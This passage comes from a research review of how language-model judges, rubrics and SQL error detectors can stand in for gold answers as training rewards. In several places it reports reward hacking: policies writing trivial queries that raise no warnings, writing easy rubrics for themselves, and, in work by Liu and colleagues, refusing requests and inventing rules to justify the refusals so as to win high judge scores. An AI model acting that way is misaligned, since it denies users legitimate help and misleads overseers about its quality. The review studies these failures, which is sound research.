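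This last detector has the best chance of catching the wrong query, because nothing in that query corresponds to "per order". Gong and colleagues give a similar example where the question asks for the players with the best average heading accuracy, and the query sorts individual ratings without averaging them. But across the four systems, the detector flagged only 4% to 12% of wrong queries, and 13% to 47% of its warnings were about correct queries.

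Because every detector is unreliable, SQLens combines them without using gold queries. Each warning counts as a vote that the query is wrong, and having no warnings counts as a vote that it is right. A statistical model estimates each detector's reliability from how the votes agree. It then gives every query a probability of being wrong, and a classifier trains on those probabilities.

The next table shows how well the combined verdict separates correct queries from wrong ones. The last column gives the same difference for a reference-free judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which simply had to decide whether each query answered the question. (The figures follow from the precision and recall that Gong and colleagues report.)

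| System that wrote the queries | Correct queries accepted | Wrong queries accepted | Difference | Difference for the judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 76% | 51% | 24 | 5 |
| DIN-SQL | 74% | 24% | 50 | 33 |
| MAC-SQL | 83% | 55% | 28 | 5 |
| CHESS | 81% | 55% | 26 | 9 |

The judge accepted 84% to 92% of the wrong queries from every system except DIN-SQL, so the detectors added a lot of information, but they still missed about half of those queries. With the better systems, the difference was slightly smaller than the 31 points Zhou measured for Qwen3-4B before training, and that judge's reward proved easy to inflate.

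The warnings also help repair queries. When Claude received them one at a time, it fixed 66 of the queries generated with the simple prompt and broke 16 correct ones. When it had to find the mistakes on its own, it fixed 22 and broke 21.

Using more detectors doesn't seem to help much in telling correct queries from wrong ones. *TraceSQL* (2026) combines 67 diagnostic features, including how well the query fits the question's requirements. Given one correct and one wrong query from databases outside its training data, it should rank the correct one higher about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure for GradeSQL's verifier is 58%.

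### What can a policy learn from these checks?

The differences in the table are a case of the reward error sensitivity that Muraleedharan Nair and colleagues define, where the error is simply being wrong. If accepted queries earn 1 and rejected ones 0, the sensitivity for CHESS is 0.26. The same measure applies to particular mistakes, and for a small learning rate the paper approximates how training changes a mistake's frequency:

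$$\Delta P(e) \approx -\,\eta\,T\,C\cdot\text{RES}(R,e)$$

Here η is the learning rate, T is the number of updates, and C is a positive constant that depends on the policy. The formula assumes the mistake is unrelated to anything else the reward measures. If the sensitivity is zero, the right-hand side is zero, and the mistake's frequency only drifts at random. This drift grows with the square root of T, so training four times as long roughly doubles it, whereas a directed change would quadruple.

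A reward made from the nine database detectors can't detect the shop mistake, because the wrong query and the gold query both pass every check. `SELECT 1;` also passes, as does a query that omits the condition on the customer's name and averages over everybody. The detectors only check for signs of trouble, and a query that does less has fewer of them to detect. A policy trained on this reward alone might well learn to write short queries that raise no warnings and don't answer the question.

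The reward that Muraleedharan Nair and colleagues propose doesn't have this problem, but only because it keeps execution match:

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{exec}} + \sum_k \beta_k R_k, \qquad \alpha \ge 0.5$$

The other terms come from the detectors, and their weights add up to at most 1 − α. A correct query therefore scores at least α, even if every detector flags it by mistake, while a query that fails execution match scores at most 1 − α. The paper suggests that the detectors would allow training on real users' questions without gold labels. But without gold labels the score has no execution term, so a wrong query that raises no warnings can outscore a correct one that does.

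The paper's evidence for such a reward comes from simulations of GRPO. Half the reward came from execution match and a quarter from each of two detectors. In one version, 30% of unnecessary joins changed the query's result. After 500 steps, the share of queries with unnecessary joins had fallen from 20% to 5.4% with execution match alone, 2.1% with perfect detectors added, and 3.3% with detectors that flagged a fifth of clean queries and missed a tenth of the errors.

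The detectors in this simulation made random mistakes, and the simulated policy had no way to learn which errors they miss. A real policy could learn this, and Wilson and colleagues found that systematic mistakes do far more damage than random ones. Nobody has yet trained a language model on the proposed reward.

The paper's estimates for real queries are also shaky. It gives the detector-based reward a sensitivity of 0.87 to join errors, which appears to be the mean of two detectors' precision on DIN-SQL's queries. About 74% of the first detector's flags were correct, and the second detector flagged only one query, correctly.

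Running time is a better argument for the database checks. Muraleedharan Nair and colleagues estimate that for 400,000 reward calculations, the nine detectors would increase the time from 5.5 hours to 8.9, and all 14 would take 64 hours.

### Do several queries return the same result?

Result agreement compares a query with other attempts at the same question. The developer samples several queries, runs them all, groups those that return the same result, and picks the largest group. This takes little extra work during GRPO training, which already samples several outputs per question.

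Suppose a policy writes five queries for Lee's average spending per order. Two average the order totals, one divides Lee's total spending by the number of orders, and two average item prices. The first three return 30 and the last two return 20, so a majority vote on the results selects 30, even though the text of the first three queries differs. But "per order" is easy to overlook, and if three of the five queries average item prices, the vote selects 20.

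Li, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *DPC*, compared ways of choosing one of five sampled queries for each of 500 BIRD questions. The table shows the percentage of chosen queries that were correct:

| How the query was chosen | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 37.0 | 48.2 | 46.0 |
| The first one that runs | 44.4 | 49.8 | 50.2 |
| A language model picks | 43.6 | 51.0 | 50.4 |
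| Result agreement | 46.4 | 51.2 | 49.4 |
| A perfect choice | 57.6 | 58.8 | 56.4 |

For Qwen and GPT-5, most of the improvement came from avoiding queries that don't run. Result agreement added two points for Qwen and 1.4 for DeepSeek, but for GPT-5 it did slightly worse than taking the first query that ran. Qwen scored lower when it judged its own queries than when it took the first one that ran.

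Models trained specifically for text-to-SQL don't gain much from result agreement either. *RETOOLSQL* (Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) describes a 31-billion-parameter model trained at JPMorganChase to run test queries and look up values before answering. It scored 74.32% on BIRD's development set and 74.77% with result agreement, a gain of about seven questions. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) reports a larger gain for a Databricks model, from 73.56% to 75.68% on BIRD's test set.

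A wrong query can also end up in the same group as a right one by accident, just as it can pass execution match when every order contains a single item. If a developer used agreement as the reward, training would reinforce a popular mistake, as with any other majority vote.

### Checking SQL against Python

DPC, which stands for dual-paradigm consistency, tries to settle the disagreement between the two largest groups instead of simply counting votes. It takes one query from each group and works in three steps:

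1. A language model picks out the tables and columns that the two queries use, then invents a few rows of data. If both queries return the same result on these rows, it tries again.
2. The model writes a Python program that answers the original question from the invented rows, all of which fit in its prompt.
3. DPC runs the program and chooses the query whose result is closer to the program's.

In the shop example, one order with items at 10 and 20 would again separate the two queries, because the wrong one returns 15 and the correct one returns 30. If the Python program totals the prices in each order and then takes the mean, it also returns 30, and DPC picks the correct query even if most of the samples were wrong.

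Unlike a judge reading the queries, a model using this method can see all the data and doesn't have to predict what a query would return. Li and colleagues also expect models to reason better in Python, because models have seen more Python in training. But the same model interprets the question each time, so if it again takes "per order" to mean "per item", the program will return 15 and confirm the wrong query.

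DPC chose correctly more often than result agreement did for all three models. On BIRD, the gain was 1.2 points for Qwen, 2.2 for DeepSeek and 1.8 for GPT-5. On Spider, the gains were between 1.0 and 1.6 points. XiYanCoder, a model specialised in SQL, gained 2.4 points on BIRD. With Qwen, DPC took about 4.2 seconds per question, compared with 0.8 for result agreement.

DPC corrected shared mistakes, though not very often. On questions where Qwen's majority was wrong, DPC got 21.4% right, while result agreement gets none right by definition. Where the majority was right, DPC overruled it 3% of the time. Overall, DPC gained about 12 questions and lost about seven.

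Judging from the percentages in the paper, five of the 12 successes seem to have been about the form of the answer, such as rounding to three decimal places, three about choosing the wrong table or column, and two about filters. That leaves at most two for every other kind of mistake, including averaging the wrong thing, as in the shop example.

Removing the step that invents data to separate the two queries lowered DPC's score by 1.4 points, which left it slightly worse than result agreement. Removing the Python program lowered the score by only 0.6 points, or three questions.

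Differences this small are hard to interpret because the questions come from BIRD Mini-Dev, where Jin and colleagues found errors in more than half of the items. One of DPC's successes is a question about the products that customers consumed in September 2013. The rejected query selected purchases by date, while the chosen query also required the customer to have an entry in a table of monthly consumption. To separate the two, the model invented a purchase by a customer with no such entry, which may never happen in the real database. The chosen query counts as correct because it matches the gold result, but the rejected one looks like an equally sensible reading of the question.

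DPC also always picks one of two queries, even when both are wrong, so its choice doesn't show that the winner is correct. Li and colleagues tested it only for choosing among finished queries, but a developer could adapt it for training by rewarding every sampled query that matches the Python result on the invented data. This would be a form of blind solving, with the Python program as the judge's own answer.

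### A judge that writes its own criteria

*Beyond Query-Level Comparison* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents RuCo-C, a judge that writes a separate rubric for each query it evaluates. It links the criteria to written critiques, so a developer can see what the judge marked as wrong. In reinforcement learning, the critiques provide a more detailed reward than pass or fail, and the method adjusts this reward as training proceeds.

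The aim is to avoid the cost of gold queries, and no person has to write the rubrics. But a method without human graders can still depend on gold queries. The paper's abstract doesn't say whether gold queries from an existing dataset helped train the judge, or whether execution match remains part of the policy's reward, as it does in the proposal by Muraleedharan Nair and colleagues. The "significant performance gains" the abstract reports therefore aren't yet evidence that a judge works without gold queries.

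For the shop question, a good rubric would require the query to add up each order before averaging, and the wrong query would fail. A judge that overlooked "per order" might instead require the average price of Lee's items, and the wrong query would pass.

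## Can rubrics, calibrated scores or specially trained judges replace the answer key?

A rubric replaces the hard question of whether an output is good with several easier ones. RuCo-C's rubrics are for SQL, but much of the research concerns tasks like medical advice, where a reply can recommend the right treatment but leave out an important warning. Other researchers keep the single question and try to answer it more reliably, either by reading the judge's probabilities or by training the judge.

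### Turning criteria into a reward

Gunjal and colleagues, in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each training question and label each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A judge then checks the policy's response against each criterion. If criterion j has weight w_j, and c_j is 1 when the response meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

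$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

One question is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer is to start with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The table shows a shortened version of the paper's rubric applied to two made-up replies. One recommends the full 780 mEq and includes the calculation, and the other consists only of "150 mEq".

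| Criterion | Weight | Full dose, with working | "150 mEq" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | Not met | Met |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | Not met | Not met |
| Shows the calculation, then the lower dose | 0.7 | Not met | Not met |
| Uses the patient's weight and test results | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
| Explains what the test results mean | 0.3 | Met | Not met |
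| Avoids giving the full dose without a warning | 0.9 | Not met | Met |
| Reward | | 0.38 | 0.36 |

The dangerous reply scores slightly higher than the correct one because the points for its working make up for the wrong dose.

The researchers also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. A dangerous dose can then outweigh everything else in the rating. The single rating worked better overall than the weighted sum.

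### How much comes from the reference answers?

The rubric above contains the correct dose, so a judge can reject a wrong one without any medical knowledge. GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote the rubrics for roughly 40,000 medical and science questions after receiving a reference answer to each one. The rubric therefore often gives the judge the most important part of the reference answer, though the judge never receives the full answer.

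When the reference is short, the rubric writer has to supply criteria that it doesn't contain. For example, one reference contains only the statement that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. The question also mentions "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of emulsifiers, and the rubric requires the response to explain how "immulcifiers" work.

To find out how much the references contribute, Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 questions from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with scoring criteria written by doctors. They tested it on 1,000 other questions from the same set:

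| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge rates from 1 to 10, no rubric or reference | 23.9% |
| Judge rates from 1 to 10 against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric that doctors wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference | 35.9% |

Using a rubric written without a reference improved the score by 8 points over the plain rating and did as well as showing the judge the reference. Letting the rubric writer see the reference added about 4 more points.

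The rubric writer doesn't have to be a strong model. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the rubrics without references, the policy still scored 31.9%, compared with 34.2% for rubrics from GPT-4o. It may matter more that the model writes the rubric before it sees any response, so a convincing response can't influence the criteria. This resembles Zhou's suggestion for extending commit-first judging to open-ended tasks.

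The criteria need to fit the question. Rubrics written for each question did better than a fixed list of criteria such as "the response is concise". The importance labels seem to matter less. With rubrics written from references, removing the labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Differences of a point or two may be due to chance, since what appears to be the same set-up scored 35.9% in one comparison and 37.2% in another.

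These scores probably overstate the advantage of rubrics, because HealthBench is also graded with rubrics. A policy that has learned to cover a checklist should do well on a test that uses one. GPT-4o-mini both gave the rewards in training and graded the main tests. Training with rubrics did improve results on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, by up to 7% relative to training with plain ratings. But the rubrics in that experiment came from reference answers, so we can't tell from it whether rubrics written without them make a policy more accurate.

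### Rubrics that models write for themselves

Some of the leading models of 2026 learn from rubrics that a model writes or applies. Agnihotri and Kapoor describe how the developers of DeepSeek-V4 dropped separate reward models and used the policy itself to grade responses using rubrics. For Kimi K3, an AI judge writes a rubric and ranks the candidate responses in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. Neither developer reports whether the judge's scores are calibrated.

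A model that writes its own grading criteria can earn more reward by writing easy ones. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) has the policy write a rubric before its answer and rewards it if the answer meets that rubric. For Lee's orders, the policy could require only that the query runs and picks out the right customer, which the wrong query does. To discourage this, the method also scores the answer against a golden rubric from outside the policy. It doesn't grade the policy's rubrics directly, and the paper assumes that training on both scores will improve them.

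A policy can also exploit a rubric it didn't write. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) treats each rubric as one sample from the many that could fit a task, and describes reward hacking as overfitting to a brittle rubric. If the rubric for a medical question rewards any mention of seeing a doctor, the policy may learn to mention it in every answer.

Even sensible criteria stop being useful once every sampled answer meets all of them, because equal rewards give GRPO no training signal. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures this by the share of response pairs in a group that have equal rewards and the share of groups in which all rewards are equal. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains the rubric writer along with the policy so that the criteria keep distinguishing between answers. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026)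 also trains both models, using GRPO for each.

A rubric criterion can distinguish between answers without showing which is correct. For example, almost any two responses differ in length. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) addresses this by rewarding the rubric writer for the share of its criteria that are valid. A criterion's validity depends on how well meeting it correlates with a correct final answer, so the method needs an answer key.

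In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a powerful outside model first researches each question and writes the rubric. To save money, the policy later takes over this work and trains on its own rubrics. The paper describes this loop as limited by the policy's reasoning ability. A judge that solves the task itself has the same limit.

Other methods bring in information from elsewhere:

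- *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) gives the judge a source, such as a passage from a scientific document, along with the rubric. The policy sees only the question, so it has to learn to answer without the passage.
- *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a rubric writer on people's preferences. Policies trained with its rubrics wrote better reports than those trained with GPT-5's rubrics or with a general rubric that people had written.
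- *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) starts from nothing but the question. DeepSeek-V4-Flash writes three answers to serve as references, then revises the rubric for up to ten rounds. These references contain only what the model already knew, so they can repeat its mistakes.

### Why plain ratings cluster

Most of these methods still end with a judge giving a score, and scores from a language model are coarse. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 judges on pairs of responses to 5,000 prompts. GPT-4 had rated one response in each pair as better. Each judge saw one response at a time and rated it ten times.

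When judges rated the same response repeatedly, the most consistent gave their most common rating 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent 40% to 50%. Language models generate text partly at random, so a judge that assigns similar probabilities to 7 and 8 will sometimes return one and sometimes the other.

The ratings were also high and close together. The better responses nearly always got high ratings, often above 8 out of 10, but two of the strongest judges gave the worse ones an average between 7 and 8. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that most responses look good when there is nothing to compare them with. On a five-point scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave both responses the same rating in about 42% of pairs. A ten-point scale reduced this to about 27%.

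A probability-weighted score, like the reward in direct-RLAIF, helps with both problems. If p(i) is the judge's probability for a rating of i, the score is

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,p(i)$$

Suppose the judge gives a rating of 8 a probability of 60% for both queries about Lee's orders. For the correct query, it gives 9 a probability of 30% and 7 a probability of 10%, so the query's average score is 8.2. For the wrong query, those two probabilities are swapped, so the average is 7.8. The calculation involves no sampling, so it gives the same result each time, and it turns a likely tie into a small difference.

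A simpler variant asks whether the response is good and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. The table shows how often each method gave the better response in a pair a higher score, averaged over ten benchmarks. (For ordinary ratings, the researchers broke ties at random.)

| Judge | Ordinary rating, 1–10 | Probability-weighted score | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% |
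| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% |
| Prometheus 7B | 66% | 0% | 7% |

Weighting by probability helped three of the judges and made Qwen3 14B much worse. Prometheus, a model trained specifically for judging, failed because it didn't follow the new prompts.

When the probabilities are unreliable, sometimes a probe can do better by using a small classifier to predict the quality of a response from the judge's internal activations. Probes reached 73% for Prometheus and 78% for Qwen3 14B. Training a probe requires pairs with a known winner, but assuming that a strong model's response was always better than a weak model's worked almost as well.

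GRPO needs a judge to rank a group of responses, so the researchers also compared the judges' rankings of 22 responses per prompt with those of GPT-5 Mini. Using probabilities raised the correlation from 0.30 to 0.45 for Llama but lowered it from 0.40 to −0.15 for Qwen3 14B, slightly worse than random. A developer therefore needs some trusted comparisons to find out which method suits a particular judge.

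Finer scores can also harm training. Suppose the judge slightly prefers the wrong query because it is tidier. An ordinary rating might produce a tie, but the probability-weighted score would favour the wrong query, and GRPO would magnify the difference. Girrbach and colleagues didn't train a policy on their scores, but Liu and colleagues used probability-weighted scores as rewards, and their policies still learned to exploit the judges.

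### Calibrating the judge's probabilities

A score of 8.2 has no fixed meaning. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor try to produce a reward that does, so that answers scored 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time. Their method has four steps:

1. The judge receives the problem, the policy's response and a typed question, which is a question with a fixed set of options. Here it asks whether the final answer is correct, and the options are "correct" and "incorrect". The judge writes no text. A specially trained output layer gives a probability for each option.
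2. The judge answers the question again with the options in the opposite order, and the method averages the two results. Language models often favour an option because of its position in the list.
3. A formula with two parameters corrects the average for overconfidence or underconfidence.
4. The corrected probability becomes the reward. Training subtracts the group's average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a small difference in probability stays small.

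If p is the average from the second step, the corrected probability is

$$r = \sigma\!\left(a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The researchers set a and b using 1,024 responses to maths problems, each labelled right or wrong. Four other models had written the responses. The fit gave a = 1.036 and b = −0.556, which lowers every score. If the judge gives "correct" a probability of 0.8 in one order and 0.7 in the other, the average is 0.75 and the reward is 0.64.

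This correction never changes the order of two answers. If the judge gives a wrong answer a higher probability of being correct than a right one, the wrong answer still gets the higher reward.

The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, trained for 100 steps on 5,584 maths problems. The table shows its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems:

| Reward used in training | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
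| None (before training) | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge on the same backbone | 75.5% |
| Calibrated decision reward | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The judge's reward worked as well as the answer key, even though the judge never saw a reference answer. Random rewards added only 0.65 points, although they have improved Qwen models at maths in earlier research. The improvement therefore came from the judge's verdicts rather than from training itself.

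The ordinary judge used the same underlying model, Qwen3.8-27B, and prompt, but lacked the special output layer. It achieved more than two-thirds of the improvement, and the remaining 1.3 points are within the margin of error. Its scores also went through the averaging and the two-parameter correction. No policy was trained on uncorrected scores, so the experiment doesn't show how much calibration helped the policy.

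There is better evidence that the scores themselves were more trustworthy. Over 25,600 answers that the policy wrote during training, the calibration error (the gap between the predicted probabilities and the actual share of correct answers) was 7.4 percentage points for the new judge and 14.1 for the ordinary one. When only one of eight answers to a problem was correct, the new judge ranked it first 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the ordinary judge. The better ranking made no difference in 57% of the groups of eight, because their answers were either all correct or all wrong.

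Throughout training, the average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy, whereas Zhou's small judge came to accept nearly everything. But this run lasted only 100 steps, and the most effective tricks in the experiments by Liu and colleagues appeared only after about 700.

### Where the calibration breaks down

An answer key is least useful on hard problems, because if all the sampled answers are wrong, they all get zero. Agnihotri and Kapoor therefore gave partial credit for reasoning that was correct up to a point. They asked the judge which step contained the first error, then added up to half of the missing reward according to how much of the solution came before it. In this version the reward is

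$$r + (1-r)\times 0.5 \times \text{progress}$$

The judge seemed to find real errors. When the policy restarted a failed solution just before the step the judge flagged, it reached the right answer 13.3% of the time, compared with 6.9% when it restarted just after that step. For a randomly chosen step, the two rates were about the same.

The researchers then trained a policy for 50 steps on only the 1,758 problems that it had solved at most three times in eight attempts. Its MATH500 accuracy rose to 74.1% with the judge's reward, compared with 75.3% with the answer key, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Adding partial credit to the answer key gave the highest score, 75.7%, though this wasn't significantly better than the answer key alone.

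On these problems the judge became overconfident. It gave answers an average 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were. This would follow from how calibration depends on the share of answers that are correct. Suppose a judge gives a certain score to 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If half of all answers are correct, an answer with that score has an 80% chance of being right. If only 17% are correct, the chance falls to 45%, even though the judge hasn't changed.

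In the set of labelled responses, 36% were correct. The scores were slightly too low in the main experiment, where the policy was correct much more often than that, and too high on the hard problems, where it was correct much less often. A developer would have to repeat the calibration with new labels each time the policy or the problems change. The researchers suggest labelling about a hundred answers to hard problems, but hard problems often have no answer key.

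The reliability of a high score also depends on the subject. On most kinds of question, answers that the uncorrected judge scored above 0.9 were right 87% to 94% of the time, but on programming problems only 74% were right. Agnihotri and Kapoor point out that a judge reading code without running it can't see every case in which the code fails. A judge reading SQL without the data would probably have similar trouble.

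So the method reduces the need for gold labels but doesn't remove it. The 1,024 labelled responses replaced an answer key for 5,584 training problems, and tests on fixed data suggest that about 100 labels would have been enough. The judge may also have benefited from its underlying model's training data, which could include some of the MATH problems with their solutions, since the problems have been public since 2021.

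Both researchers work at FuturixAI, which built the judge, although the company has released the model for anyone to test. They ran each version of the training only once, with one small policy and a judge 15 times its size.

### Training a judge for the job

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* used labels only to adjust the judge's scores, but labels can also be used to train the judge itself. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the dominant method, in which the judge compares two responses and earns a reward of 1 if its verdict matches a gold label. The judge then learns much as a policy does from an answer key.

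In *RLLM*, Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues trained a judge to grade single responses this way. It is the same judge as in the longer paper by Aggarwal and colleagues. The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 16 responses to each of a set of maths and science problems whose answers, such as formulas, are hard for a program to compare. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, labelled each response as correct or incorrect. The judge, Qwen3-32B, trained on 18,774 of these examples, split evenly between correct and incorrect. It reasoned about each response before giving a verdict, and received a reward of 1 if the verdict matched the label.

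The paper's examples show that gpt-oss-120b identified correct responses by comparing them with reference answers. The trained judge can grade without a reference, but its training labels depended on one.

The next table compares judges with and without a reference answer. Each judge's accuracy comes from a balanced test, where guessing would score 50%. The last column shows the policy's average accuracy on five mathematics competitions after training with that judge. Before training, it was 35.2%.

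| Judge | Reference shown? | Judge's accuracy | Policy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | No | 56.6% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Yes | 70.6% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | No | 70.3% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 87.1% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained as a judge | No | 81.1% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained as a judge | Yes | 92.4% | 43.2% |

Giving the smallest judge a reference improved its accuracy about as much as increasing its size 19-fold. References also made the larger judges more accurate, but the policy trained with those judges did equally well without them.

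Training the judge seems to have raised the policy's accuracy by 1.5 points, but this gain is doubtful. Nearly all of it comes from one competition, where accuracy rose from 26.7% to 33.3%. Those figures correspond to 8 and 10 problems solved out of 30, so they look like the results of a single attempt, although the paper reports averaging over 16 attempts. Across the other four competitions, average accuracy is 45.7% with the untrained judge and 45.9% with the trained one.

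The evidence that a reference-free judge can improve a policy is much stronger. Training with the trained judge raised the policy's score in the same competitions from 10.3% to 31.3%, with the policy's step-by-step reasoning mode switched off. Training with the reference-based version raised it to 28.3%.

Rewards from a program that compared final answers with the references gave only 12.3%, but this test was unfair because the researchers had chosen training problems whose answers such a program couldn't check. When they trained on problems that it could check and tested the policy with its reasoning mode on, the program's rewards gave 39.6% and the reference-free judge's gave 41.2%.

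The judge also needed to be trained on answers from the policy it would grade. Training it on answers from a Llama model or a larger Qwen model made it better at grading those models' answers, but a policy trained with that judge did slightly worse than one trained with an untrained judge. A developer may therefore need fresh labels for each new policy. The same training improved the accuracy of a smaller judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, by only 0.3 points.

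Aggarwal and colleagues report that training with a specially trained judge made a policy worse. The judge was a small reference-based model that decides whether two answers are equivalent. On 168 difficult comparisons, it agreed with people 83% of the time, compared with 95% for gpt-oss-120b. When a 4-billion-parameter policy trained on complex mathematical answers with the small judge, its average score fell from 13.3% to 9.5%. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the score rose to 31.8%.

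This is hard to reconcile with the table above, where judges with 57% and 70% accuracy both helped. The two accuracy tests used different answers, so the percentages aren't comparable. The small judge's mistakes may also have been more systematic, and Wilson and colleagues found systematic mistakes far more harmful than random ones.

### Tasks that have no answers

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained policies on 1,000 ordinary chatbot requests, which have no correct answer to compare against. Qwen3-1.7B, rather than a trained judge, compared pairs of its own responses and scored each response from 0 to 10. A response's reward was its average score across all its comparisons.

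The table shows how often a larger model preferred the policy's responses to a fixed set of responses from another model. The scalar reward models in the middle rows are networks trained on preferences to output a score without reasoning.

| Reward used in training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2% | 6.4% | 6.9% |
| Scalar reward model (Athene) | 42.6% | 4.3% | 15.8% |
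| Scalar reward model (Skywork) | 47.2% | 6.0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B judging itself | 49.2% | 8.5% | 14.7% |

Having the policy judge its own responses worked at least as well as using the two scalar reward models on two of the three tests. With an 8-billion-parameter policy, it worked better than either reward model on all three. Comparing responses also worked better than rating them one at a time, which gave 46.2%, 5.3% and 12.4%.

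However, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did the grading. Liu and colleagues' policies got very high marks from GPT-4.1 on the same Arena-Hard benchmark by refusing requests and inventing rules to justify the refusals. Whitehouse and colleagues don't report such behaviour, but the scores alone can't rule it out.

They expect that a trained judge would do better on these tasks too, but leave this for future work. For maths, the judge was trained on labels made by comparing responses with reference answers. For chatbot requests, the paper proposes using a stronger model's scores as labels, so the judge would learn that model's preferences and mistakes.

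## How should a judge be tested and used where gold answers do not exist?

Suppose a company wants to train a model to write SQL for its own database. It has thousands of questions from its staff but no gold queries, and it plans to use a language model as the judge. Before using the judge's verdicts as a reward, the company needs to know how often the judge accepts wrong queries. Measuring this requires paying an expert to label some queries as right or wrong, but a few cheaper tests can rule out bad judges first.

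### Tests that need no labels

In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) set out a procedure for testing judges without gold answers. They needed a judge for an AI coach that gives feedback to dental hygiene students. They trained two small models as coaches, in three versions each, and had five judges score 1,200 responses on seven measures, including correctness and safety.

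The first step is to check whether the judge's scores are usable. Gemma-4-31B failed to return a score in 1.6% of cases, and 8% of Qwen3.8-27B's scores fell between the permitted levels. In four of the six sets of responses, GPT-6.1 Sol gave every response full marks for following instructions, so a policy would learn nothing from those marks as a reward.

Such an audit can also expose bugs in the software around the judge. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a run in which a small model appeared to give no incorrect answers to 200 trivia questions, although the researchers had already read some incorrect ones. The program that read the judge's verdicts searched for "CORRECT" first, which also matches "INCORRECT", so it counted incorrect answers as correct.

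The company can then test whether the judge contradicts itself. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 13 models six answers to each of 650 questions and had them compare every pair in both orders. They counted how often the verdict changed with the order. Since a judge can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, they also counted how many verdicts would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. The more consistent judges tended to do better on two benchmarks with human labels, with rank correlations of about 0.8 and 0.9.

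Judges were inconsistent far more often when all six answers came from the same model, as in a GRPO group. Even the best judges in the test, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of these cases. But a consistent judge can still be wrong, since one that always prefers the shorter query is consistent and would choose the wrong query in the shop example every time.

Planted errors come closer to testing whether a judge is correct. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) makes some changes that should reverse a verdict and others, such as adding blank lines or paraphrasing, that should not. For the company, a program could delete the condition on the customer's name from a query, or replace a sum with an average, then run the original and altered queries to confirm that their results differ.

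An error planted to test a judge has to be a real error. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) plants errors in medical answers, then has a language model check that each is of the intended type and could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The judge should also find the right fault. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) scores judges on the reasons they give, because in its task a judge can easily flag a document for the wrong reason.

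In DeShong and colleagues' study, which had no planted errors, 35 responses ran on until they reached the length limit, mostly with repeated, unrelated or made-up text. Four of the judges scored these responses 0.37 to 0.55 lower for relevance than comparable ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Granite-4.2-30B scored the two groups almost the same, with averages of 0.98 and 0.99.

When the policy writes database queries, the judge can also be tested without labels. If three queries for an unambiguous question return 30, 20 and 15, at most one result is right, so a judge that accepts all three has made at least two mistakes. Adding up these mistakes across questions gives a minimum number of false positives, but it misses every question where the judge accepts only one result and that result is wrong.

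None of these tests measures the false-positive rate. The policy's own mistakes may be much harder to spot than planted ones, especially after training has favoured mistakes the judge accepts.

### Why agreement between judges is weak evidence

DeShong and colleagues also compared three smaller judges with two commercial ones, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Two of the smaller judges ranked responses much as the commercial judges did. On six of the seven measures, their agreement with the commercial judges wasn't clearly different from the commercial judges' agreement with each other.

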